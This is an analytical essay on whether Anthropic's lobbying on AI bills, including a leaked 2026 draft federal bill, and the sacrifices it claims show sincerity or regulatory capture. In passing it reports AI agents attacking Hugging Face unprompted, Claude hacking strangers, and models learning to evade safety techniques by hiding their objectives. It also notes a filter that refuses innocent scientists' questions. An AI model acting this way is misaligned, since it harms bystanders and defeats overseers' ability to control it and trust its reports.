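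By mid-2026 Anthropic was publicly asking for mandatory tests and audits, which it had partly resisted two years earlier. Amodei had raised this possibility in August 2024, when he told Newsom that prescriptive rules could make more sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had learned which safety practices worked. The change came roughly on that schedule. The forecast is some evidence for the sincere-middle reading, because Anthropic made it before anyone knew how politics or its own business would turn out. But by summer 2026 the company was also many times richer and could afford audits far more easily, so the positioning reading predicts the same change.

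### Where the requests fit a charge of capture

| Bill | Anthropic's request | Compared with the existing text | Compared with existing law | Accelerationists' charge | Safety advocates' charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Keep published plans and liability, and cut most state powers to act before harm | Weaker | Stricter | The bill is capture by big companies | Anthropic gutted enforcement |
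| Moratorium on state laws, Congress, 2025 | Reject it | Stricter | No change | Anthropic wants to regulate the nation through Democratic states | Amodei asked only for transparency in its place |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Reduce the risk of large fines for minor violations | Weaker | Stricter, if a milder bill passed | Part of the state "frenzy" | Clark misdescribed a bill that spared small companies |
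| SB 53, California, 2025 | Pass it, after seeking a stronger text by Amodei's account | No change at the time of endorsement | Stricter | Anthropic caused the "frenzy" and hurt startups | The law is diluted |
| Massachusetts proposal, 2026 | Support for regular outside evaluations | No change known | Stricter | The same general charge | Anthropic's lobbying falls short of its public positions |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Pass it, by Amodei's account | Not stated | Stricter | The same general charge | The same general charge |

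Accelerationists and safety advocates disagreed about Anthropic's direction largely because they judged it against different baselines. Accelerationists mostly compared its positions with existing law, and it nearly always wanted more regulation than that. Safety advocates compared them with the existing text of each bill, and in 2024 and with RAISE, Anthropic wanted less regulation than the text contained. The moratorium is an exception, because Anthropic opposed a looser rule there and safety advocates objected to what Amodei would accept as a substitute.

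The two requests about cloud computing in SB 1047 nevertheless support a charge of corrosive capture better than the rest. The identity checks and uniform prices would have fallen largely on companies that rent out computing power, including Amazon and Google. By then, those two had invested $6 billion in Anthropic, according to Lovely. Anthropic had already argued that the checks duplicated federal requirements and that pricing had nothing to do with catastrophe. Both reasons may be sound, and startups had complained about the pricing rule too. But the requests favored Anthropic's main investors, so the company needs stronger evidence than its own assurance.

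Anthropic's liability proposal fits entry-barrier capture better, although accelerationists rarely mention it. Anthropic wanted courts to ask whether a developer's safety plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards", and it expected those practices to emerge from the companies' own experience. The leading developers would then have helped set the standard for later ones. A newcomer that had just crossed the $100 million threshold might have had to match the safety work of companies with much larger staffs. Courts often judge carelessness by industry custom, so the idea is ordinary law, and Anthropic would have faced the same standard. The proposal could still have raised rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman describe.

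*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* argued that OpenAI, Google and Meta had proved the capture charge "exactly wrong" by opposing the bill. Their opposition does make a joint plot by the biggest firms implausible, but it doesn't by itself clear Anthropic, because a single firm may gain from a rule that its rivals oppose. The same is true of the evaluations in Massachusetts. But if Anthropic had wanted SB 1047 to hurt those rivals, it had little reason to spend the summer of 2024 asking legislators to weaken the bill.

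## The draft federal bill leaked in October 2026

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic showed a few congressional offices a confidential draft of a federal bill, which Politico obtained and published. The draft is a better test of Anthropic's motives than its letters on state bills, which the company knew anyone might read, because a company that wanted to look responsible while escaping regulation would ask for one thing in public and another in private. Anthropic had published a list of requests four months earlier, and where the two texts differ, the draft is mostly easier on the company.

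### From the published framework to the confidential draft

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of rules it wanted governments to impose on developers of the most capable models. Developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish summaries of the results, hire an outside evaluator and report serious incidents within 15 days.

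The framework went well beyond SB 53 by proposing to give governments the "legal authority to block or deter" dangerous releases. In an essay that month, Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that aircraft pass technical inspections before anyone flies in them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He later wrote that no other big AI company had supported such a power before, and that nobody had pressed Anthropic to.

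Some congressional offices then asked to see the framework as a bill. Amodei said, in an account translated by 凤凰网, that he told his staff to go ahead to show that Anthropic was serious and not just posing in public. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft was the framework translated into legislative language and that the company had shared it with a small number of offices. He added that it did not include everything Anthropic wants to become law.

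Politico published the draft on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document last edited on September 29, with every page marked privileged and confidential. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section, blanks for the penalties and three possible titles. Anthropic's name did not appear in it, but Cimino's reply confirmed where it came from.

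Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a longer June draft, the Great American AI Act, which Mollenkamp reported would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. LawAI, a legal institute, noted that Trahan attributed her support to the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

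### Who the draft would cover, and who would check them

The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and adds a $500 million revenue test. Both figures come from the framework. The lower computing threshold would cover more models, but the revenue test protects small companies, as it does in SB 53.

Accelerationists could still object to one definition, because its count of operations includes any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A startup that fine-tunes a large open model, as Sacks said Cursor had done, might become a "frontier developer" if a court decided it had trained the resulting model. But Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to exempt cheap adaptations, so the wording may be an oversight. The revenue test would also limit the harm.

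Under the draft, outside evaluators would grade each large developer's models every 180 days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. The draft is stricter on this point than California's SB 53, which requires no outside evaluation.

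The FRONTIER Act is even stricter about who may act as an evaluator. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that Anthropic's draft had no standards or licenses for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

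The draft let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This doesn't answer Bullock's objection, because an evaluator paid a flat fee still wants the developer to rehire it in six months. A strict evaluator could lose all its customers even if no fee depended on the result.

In its framework, Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also called for published standards and for evaluators to be paid from a common fund, so that they would not depend on the companies they judged. The draft left the choice of evaluator to the developer and, according to Hashim, did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

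### Blocking a dangerous model

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend it.

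Anthropic took the two numbers from California law, so they are not a new concession to industry. The requirement that harm be imminent matters more. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The attack hurt no one and did little damage. To block a model that had behaved this way, the government would have to show that a far worse attack was about to happen.

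The government would also have to build a case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

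Anthropic's size shows why he might worry. At its annual revenue rate of $65 billion, the company takes in about $8 billion every 45 days. An order that cost it an eighth of that would match the $1 billion in damage that the draft treats as a catastrophe. A judge who compared only those two sums would need to be nearly certain of such a disaster before stopping the model. Real judges would not be so mechanical, and they would probably consider the victims without a reminder, since the government has to prove an imminent catastrophe to get an order at all. But the instruction still favors the developer, and more so as its revenue grows.

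Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. Cimino had compared the draft with how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical risks. Mowshowitz replied that people can weigh ordinary dangers like these against benefits, but a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace safety, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

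### Preemption, and what the critics liked

The draft would stop states from imposing their own rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers. It would leave in place state laws on children, civil rights and whistleblowers, and would still allow lawsuits under state common law. The FRONTIER Act is mostly similar. According to Hashim, both bills would override SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which Amodei believes Anthropic helped to pass.

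Anthropic's draft went further by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, argued that a federal law that overrides state laws should at least be able to evolve. Under this draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

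The override would probably have covered the Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluations every four months, which Anthropic supported. The company was backing a state rule while privately suggesting a federal law that would have replaced it with a looser one. A national standard might still be worth losing the stricter state rule, since it would bind developers in every state and Massachusetts had not yet passed anything.

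Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act. He praised its rules on companies' security. The draft also addressed models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. These provisions would have put real duties on Anthropic, and a company interested only in weak regulation had no need to volunteer for them.

| Term in the leaked draft | How it compares | What it fits |
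|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations and a $500 million revenue test | Covers more models than SB 53, with the same revenue figure | Neither kind of capture, apart from a possible burden on companies that fine-tune open models |
| Evaluations every 180 days by self-certified evaluators | Stricter than SB 53, weaker than the FRONTIER Act | Corrosive capture, if the alternative is the FRONTIER Act |
| Danger to over 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California law | Neither |
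| Blocking only by court order, after proof of imminent danger | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim | Corrosive capture, unless the main danger is abuse by officials |
| Override of state rules, including suspensions | Broader than the FRONTIER Act | Corrosive capture |
| Duties on security, containment and automated research | Stronger than the FRONTIER Act | Neither |

The draft therefore supports the safety advocates' case much more than the accelerationists'. Under its terms, a developer could release a model without permission, and the government would have to go to court to stop it. If Anthropic secretly wanted the long approval queues that Sacks had predicted, in order to hold up its rivals, a confidential bill was the natural place to ask for them. Amodei's public comparison with aircraft inspections was closer to what Sacks feared than Anthropic's private draft was.

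But the draft can't establish corrosive capture, because it never changed a law and it reveals what Anthropic asked for without revealing why.

### How Anthropic defended the draft

Cimino answered the critics within days. He conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. He said Anthropic's position since 2024 had been that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, but that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that didn't limit regulation somewhere.

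Mowshowitz did not think the draft was a very strong standard. Anthropic's own framework supports his view, since it said Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". The draft did not meet that condition because it relied on self-certified evaluators and the mildest of the framework's options for blocking.

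Cimino said that courts should apply a meaningful standard when the government tries to block a model, because that power is open to abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse because in June the Trump administration had ordered a halt to foreign use of two of its models, Mythos and Fable. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) treated the episode as evidence that a more stable system of regulation is needed. Masnick (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off access to the models after the government imposed export controls on them. The government acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted it to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

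Hashim and Mowshowitz both concluded that the draft came from a company trying to protect itself from the government. That would explain why it limited officials' discretion over evaluators as well as over blocking models. Self-protection is also a more sympathetic motive than profit, because a government that can ban any model at will can punish a company for its politics, and the public shares an interest in preventing that.

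However, the court clause might not have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June. Cimino said the draft did not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If he was right, officials could have kept using those powers, and the clause would mainly have limited the new power to block models on safety grounds. But the draft also barred other agencies from suspending a model, which suggests they could not have used their existing powers to do so. A court would have had to decide which reading was correct.

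In his long post on X in early December, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes, saying that the preemption clause was too broad and that his staff should not have packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill. He also wrote that he had never read the text. He said that if Anthropic had been seriously trying to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington, much as he had labored over SB 1047.

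This makes the draft weaker evidence of Amodei's intentions, but not of Anthropic's, since someone at the company wrote the clauses and someone sent them to Congress. His account is also hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same post, that Anthropic's private advocacy has always matched its public proposals. His own admission shows that the two did not match on preemption.

Haste is a plausible explanation, given the draft's blanks and empty section. But the draft was milder than the framework on three points: evaluators, blocking and preemption. If haste alone caused these differences, and each was as likely to hurt Anthropic as to help it, all three would have helped it only one time in eight. That is modest evidence, and it is weaker than the figure suggests, because critics were looking for concessions to Anthropic and a single worry about hostile officials could account for all three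 differences.

### Whether a court can be stricter than an agency

Amodei argued that a procedure that looks lenient can turn out to be strict. He wrote that agencies with open-ended power over releases often don't have to follow a disciplined process and so may approve them too easily, while agencies that have to justify their decisions, for instance to a court, tend to be more rigorous. He acknowledged that Anthropic had some bias but asked safety advocates not to dismiss such arguments automatically, because the company had practical experience of training and releasing models.

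He gave no example of an agency that became stricter once it had to go to court. The danger behind the argument is real, because an official who can approve a model without giving reasons can also approve it as a favor. But an agency that has to win in court before it can act may bring very few cases. It would have to persuade a judge, who would not defer to its expertise, that a disaster was imminent. Mowshowitz pointed out that its only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator the developer chose.

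As a compromise, Anthropic's framework allowed the agency to impose a temporary block in an emergency, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials would still have to justify the block, but the model would be offline in the meantime. Amodei's argument supports involving a court, but it is a poor reason to make the government wait for a ruling before acting.

Some investors' objection to government power over AI seems to have depended partly on who held that power. Masnick noticed that some who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful models cheered when President Trump restricted Anthropic's. So accelerationists may not all welcome the draft's court procedure, even though it limits the government's power over AI companies.

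### The draft and "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The contrast is sharpest with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI. AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded Amodei that every developer should act as if the incident had been its own. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

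He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them at other companies.

The essay appeared 17 days before the last edit to the draft, which left these ideas out. The draft's evaluators would report every 180 days, about as long as the shorter of Amodei's two estimates of how soon a swarm might be able to seize the internet. Cimino said the ideas were so new that his team was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. That is a fair reason to leave out limits on the pace of research, which would be hard to define, but it is less convincing for embedded evaluators, because Anthropic had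 already decided it could accept them.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei wrote, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that following it should not protect a company from lawsuits. His December post added that waiting periods would slow the cycle in which AI builds better AI, and that the government should be able to delay or block a release on safety grounds.

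| Subject | Framework, June | Leaked draft, September | Second essay and post, November and December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent, with published standards and possibly licenses | Self-certified and chosen by the developer | Embedded, with access like an employee's |
| State laws | Override them only for a very strong federal law, and narrowly | Override several kinds of rule, including suspensions | Let states go further in most areas |
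| Blocking models | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | Court order after proof of imminent danger | Delay or block releases on safety grounds, perhaps through a court |
| Pace of development | No limit | No limit | Waiting periods for AI that improves itself |

The private text was the mildest of the three, as the positioning reading predicts. The backlash could also explain why Anthropic asked for more in November. But on preemption, Anthropic mostly returned in the second essay to the position it had published in June, before anyone had criticized the draft, so the essay was not simply a concession to angry advocates.

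Mowshowitz's reaction suggests that he objected to the preemption clause itself and was not using it as a pretext for attacking Anthropic. He strongly agreed with what Amodei now wrote about state laws and lawsuits, but he kept his broader complaint. He still considered even the best practices in Anthropic's "Race to the Top", its attempt to make companies compete on safety, "woefully inadequate".

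Amodei promised that Anthropic would support the measures in his second essay and said this would soon become clear. The promise is worth more than his account of the past because outsiders can check it against the company's position on each new bill. But the words "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for some preemption, and Amodei said the company might change its proposals as it learned more.

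### A company that helps write its own laws

People who never wanted these laws see the same history differently. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is pressuring the government to regulate AI*, published in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Laidlaw (2026) attacked the November essay and complained that "no one elected Amodei to legislate himself and his competitors". The December post contains better material for his argument. In it, Amodei described drafting alternative versions of SB 1047 himself, feeding a draft into SB 53 and ordering staff to write federal language at the request of congressional offices. He offered this as proof of effort on behalf of safety, but an accelerationist who already suspects capture would read it as a confession.

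The September essay had met a similar response. Rod Trent, a technology blogger, argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that talk of slowing frontier development "functions like a moat". He noted that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all quickly agreed with Amodei, which would be less surprising if a slower race helped the companies already ahead. But a limit on the most advanced models would also hold back the leaders while others caught up, so whether it protected them would depend on which companies it covered.

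Some people who favor regulation share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, and he called the lack of constraints on the leading companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially with guidance from a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

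Helping to write a bill is not in itself regulatory capture. Legislators often lack technical knowledge, and some of them had asked for this text. The complaint is stronger when the help is secret. Calvin, Bullock and the others could correct the draft only because somebody leaked it, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause only after they objected in public.

Anthropic has since also influenced federal legislation drafted by others. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill on catastrophic AI risks, and that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. It considered the bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. The delay would be evidence against corrosive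 capture if Anthropic was holding out for stricter rules, but if it wanted milder ones, the delay would be better evidence of such capture than the leaked draft is.

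## What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

Anthropic's sacrifices may be better evidence of its motives than its proposals to lawmakers, because a company that only pretends to care about safety should be less willing to give things up for it. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Dario Amodei argued about this on X in October 2026, after the draft federal bill leaked. Calvin listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was, and Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices.

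### When a sacrifice is evidence of motive

The economist Michael Spence explained costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant is. Suppose one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and schooling makes neither group more productive. An amount of schooling *s* costs the first group *s*, because they find studying hard, but costs the second group only *s*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with that much schooling and 1 to everyone else.

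Schooling therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers will get the schooling only if *s* is below 1, and more productive workers will get it if *s* is below 2. If employers ask for 1.5, only the more productive workers study, and employers can identify them by their diplomas even though they learned nothing useful. If employers ask for 0.8, everybody studies, and diplomas don't help employers tell the two groups apart.

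A company's sacrifice works similarly, except that sincere and insincere companies may face the same cost and differ in what they value. Let *c* be the cost of an act, *r* what the company expects to earn back from it, and *v* the value a sincere company places on the added safety. An insincere company will go ahead if *r* is greater than *c*, and a sincere one will go ahead if *r* + *v* is greater than *c*. The act distinguishes between them only if *c* is between *r* and *r* + *v*.

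For example, a company might turn down a $100 million contract on principle. If it expected to gain $150 million from customers who admired the decision, even an insincere company would turn the contract down. If it expected to gain $20 million, only a company that cared about the principle would do so.

This section counts the losses and gains Anthropic expected when it made its decision. If it saw a 5% chance of a $2 billion penalty, its expected loss was $100 million, even if it later had to pay the full penalty. A loss nobody foresaw is bad luck and is little evidence of motive.

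Anthropic is also now so wealthy that sacrifices which would have hurt it in 2024 matter little. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day.

### The two lists

Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's list and summarized Amodei's answers.

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house team to design chips | Ordinary business, begun before he called for a slower pace |
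| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| Massive use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which drops the promise to slow or stop alone | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside that policy, with nothing binding on models used inside the company | The same |
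| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed misconfiguration when Claude hacked strangers | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place," after a White House accord on superintelligence | The same |
| The draft federal bill | The same |

Amodei's list included support for SB 53 and export controls, strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos, the clash with the Department of War and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also cited Anthropic's long safety reports, its June policy essay and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these acts "far outweigh" Calvin's examples.

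Amodei and Calvin each picked examples that supported his own case, so neither list is a fair sample of what Anthropic does. Amodei also knows of sacrifices and compromises that Calvin has never heard about. Comparing the length of the lists would be pointless anyway, because one act that an insincere company would never copy is stronger evidence of sincerity than a dozen acts it would copy.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory also weakens his defense. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

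If he is right, responsible practices are profitable, and a company with no interest in safety will copy them for the money. That would be good for safety, but the better the Race to the Top works, the less these practices would show about what any company believes, including Anthropic.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Both claims can be true if responsible practices usually pay but Anthropic takes them further than the reward justifies. In that case, the evidence of Anthropic's sincerity is what it does beyond the point where those practices pay.

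### Support for laws, and political money

SB 53 added little to Anthropic's work, since the law mostly required it to publish plans and reports of a kind it already produced. Supporting the law hurt the company more politically. Amodei described supporting state laws at that time as "politically perilous", and David Sacks's attacks show he was right. Leicht noted in late 2025 that Anthropic had not been invited to a high-level White House event on AI, though he thought it had not yet lost government contracts or support.

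In return, Anthropic gained a say in the law's contents and goodwill among safety advocates and California legislators. An insincere company might have accepted the same bargain.

Anthropic also spent money on politics through its $40 million gift to Public First Action, which opposes Leading the Future, a political committee that backs accelerationist policies. That is a large sum for a campaign, but Anthropic took in as much in a little over five hours in the third quarter of 2026. Leicht had predicted such gifts and warned that opponents would accuse Anthropic of funding the people who want to slow AI down, so the company could have foreseen the hostility.

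He also suggested that Anthropic's leaders could donate as individuals, as Greg Brockman of OpenAI had done, to keep the company at some distance from the cause. Anthropic donated in its own name, so it received more of both the blame and the credit.

The gift and lobbying budgets reveal little about motive, because a company seeking laws that hurt its rivals would also fund friendly candidates and spend on lobbying. Spending shows how much a company cares about the outcome, but only the legislative text it lobbies for can show which outcome it wants.

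### Biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos

Anthropic's models refuse many requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei wrote that trials of how much the models could help had produced worrying results, and that the company had blocked possible attempts at misuse. Mowshowitz, who approves of the filtering, called it "crazy aggressive". The models sometimes refuse scientists' innocent questions too, and those scientists can switch to a competitor.

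A company interested only in money would also want some protection, because one attack traced to Claude could ruin it. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe caused by AI might be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Having a filter is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic cares about more than money, but the filter's strictness may be stronger evidence. Anthropic can see how many harmless requests it refuses and has kept the filter anyway, so it is knowingly giving up some business, though outsiders can't tell how much.

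Anthropic delayed Mythos because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It had found 271 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Amodei said an earlier release would have helped the company commercially. Delaying a model costs less than never releasing it, since most of the sales come later, but a delay can still be expensive in an industry where a lead lasts months.

The delay also benefited Anthropic. Calling Mythos too dangerous to sell was a striking way to advertise it, and the model's hacking abilities helped persuade Representative Lori Trahan to support federal regulation. Anthropic would have faced lawsuits if criminals had used Mythos in a major attack soon after its release. Demand for Claude was also growing faster than the company had planned, and if it was short of computing hardware, it gave up less by holding back an expensive model.

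Mowshowitz suspected that legitimate considerations the public couldn't see had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the cases on Amodei's list, though he didn't say which. He saw no "nefarious schemes" in any of them. But if Anthropic had no choice in those cases, they don't count as sacrifices.

### The clash with the Department of War

Early in 2026, the Department of War wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February that federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products, according to Nolan, and the department labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026) described Anthropic as the first American company to receive that label.

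The most obvious loss was the company's $200 million agreement with the department. Even if all of that money had come in one year, it would have been about 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in October 2025 and less than half a percent of the May 2026 rate, which *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts at $47 billion.

The label could do far more damage than losing the contract. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. If the label drove away customers worth, for illustration, 2% of sales at the May rate, Anthropic would lose $940 million a year, almost five times the value of the contract. Total revenue kept growing after February, so any such loss is hard to see from outside.

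Anthropic has had mixed results in court, Nolan reported. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider.

There is good evidence that Anthropic foresaw much of this. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that the company's statement the day before had promised that, if the government took such measures, it would keep supplying the department until a more willing competitor could take over. So when Anthropic refused to give in, it knew about the threat and knew that a rival would probably get the work. After the president's order, Amodei still "won't budge on 'red lines'", according to the headline of Ma (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we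 are patriotic Americans’*.

Anthropic had also worked to stay on good terms with the administration. Four months earlier, Amodei had published his statement on how much the company and the administration had in common, which suggests that he valued the access he later lost.

Anthropic did not choose all of its losses. In the April interview Amodei apologized for how he had handled the crisis and called it one of the most "disorienting" in the company's history, though he still planned to sue. He apologized for criticizing the Pentagon but kept the restrictions, so he seems to have regretted the part of the dispute that served no principle. Whatever Anthropic lost through that criticism was the result of a mistake and shouldn't count as a sacrifice.

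In June, California's government made a deal to use Anthropic's AI. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) described the deal as part of Governor Newsom's effort to make the state a testing ground. There is no evidence that the quarrel with Washington led to the deal, but a Democratic governor had little reason to hold the quarrel against the company. Anthropic may also have won admirers among recruits and customers.

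Months before the clash, Leicht had considered whether Anthropic had a longer-term motive for keeping its distance from Trump. If voters turned against AI and the technology executives close to him, Anthropic would be safer after the 2028 election. Leicht thought principle was the simpler explanation, and he pointed out that waiting for 2028 was an odd plan for people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years.

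Platformer argued that if Anthropic had given in, nothing would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to build the kind of systems the company was founded to prevent. This suggests that Anthropic refused out of conviction. But that conviction was about surveillance and weapons, so the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic is equally sincere in its position on licensing, preemption or open models.

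### China and the gift of stock

Amodei counted two policies on China as sacrifices. Export controls on advanced chips slow Chinese developers, including those whose open models compete with Claude, so supporting the controls could be a way to raise rivals' costs. If that fully explained the support, other American AI companies should want the controls just as much, but Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI was ceasing to support them.

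Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude to companies based in China is better evidence of sincerity, because the company is giving up customers its competitors are free to serve. Anthropic may have hoped to please officials in Washington or make its models harder to copy. But goodwill in Washington can't have been worth much by October, when Amodei was still defending the policy long after the government had turned against the company.

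The gift of stock is by far the largest item in dollars. If the 5% refers to the whole company, the gift was worth about $48 billion at the May valuation of $965 billion, or about 240 times the value of the agreement with the Department of War. In September, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 60% chance that the company would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At $2 trillion, 5% of the company would be worth $100 billion.

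The other shareholders keep 95% of the company, so they break even if the gift makes Anthropic about 5.3% more valuable. Public trust might be worth that much to a company about to sell its shares, but the gift would be a very expensive way to buy that trust. It therefore looks like real generosity. The gift is weaker evidence about regulatory capture, because the fund's shares rise in value with Anthropic's profits. A company that wanted rules to protect those profits could give away 5% of them and still gain from the rules.

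### The abandoned promise to stop

In earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic promised to halt development if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in version 3, published in early 2026. Calvin described the change as Anthropic giving up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks.

This is what the positioning reading predicts, that a company will keep a pledge while doing so is easy and drop it once it might become hard. There are signs that the old pledge was becoming harder to keep. In October, Anthropic described to investors the kind of situation the pledge was meant for. It said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

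A sincere company could have dropped it too, if it thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to less careful developers. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends this reasoning in general terms, rejecting the view that a worried company must stop even if the race would continue without it. He would prefer a worldwide pause. Failing that, he wants the most careful companies to build a lead and use it for safety research at the last possible moment.

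In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) concludes from Anthropic's conduct that the company has roughly this plan, but expects its lead to be less than a month by the time it is needed. Until the last moment, a company sincerely following such a plan looks the same as one that simply wants to win, which limits the plan's value as evidence.

Other critics think the company's leaders are failing by their own standards. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence under such circumstances has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change them. He is accusing the leaders of inconsistency, which doesn't have to mean they are insincere. But the criticism does suggest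 that the company's stated fears influence its conduct less than one would expect.

The "frontier compliance framework" on Calvin's list raises a narrower problem. If a law holds a company to the safety plan it files, the company could file a weaker plan and keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document that the law doesn't cover. Amodei defended the framework as another source of flexibility. It may be prudent, but it reduces what Anthropic gave up by supporting laws that require such plans.

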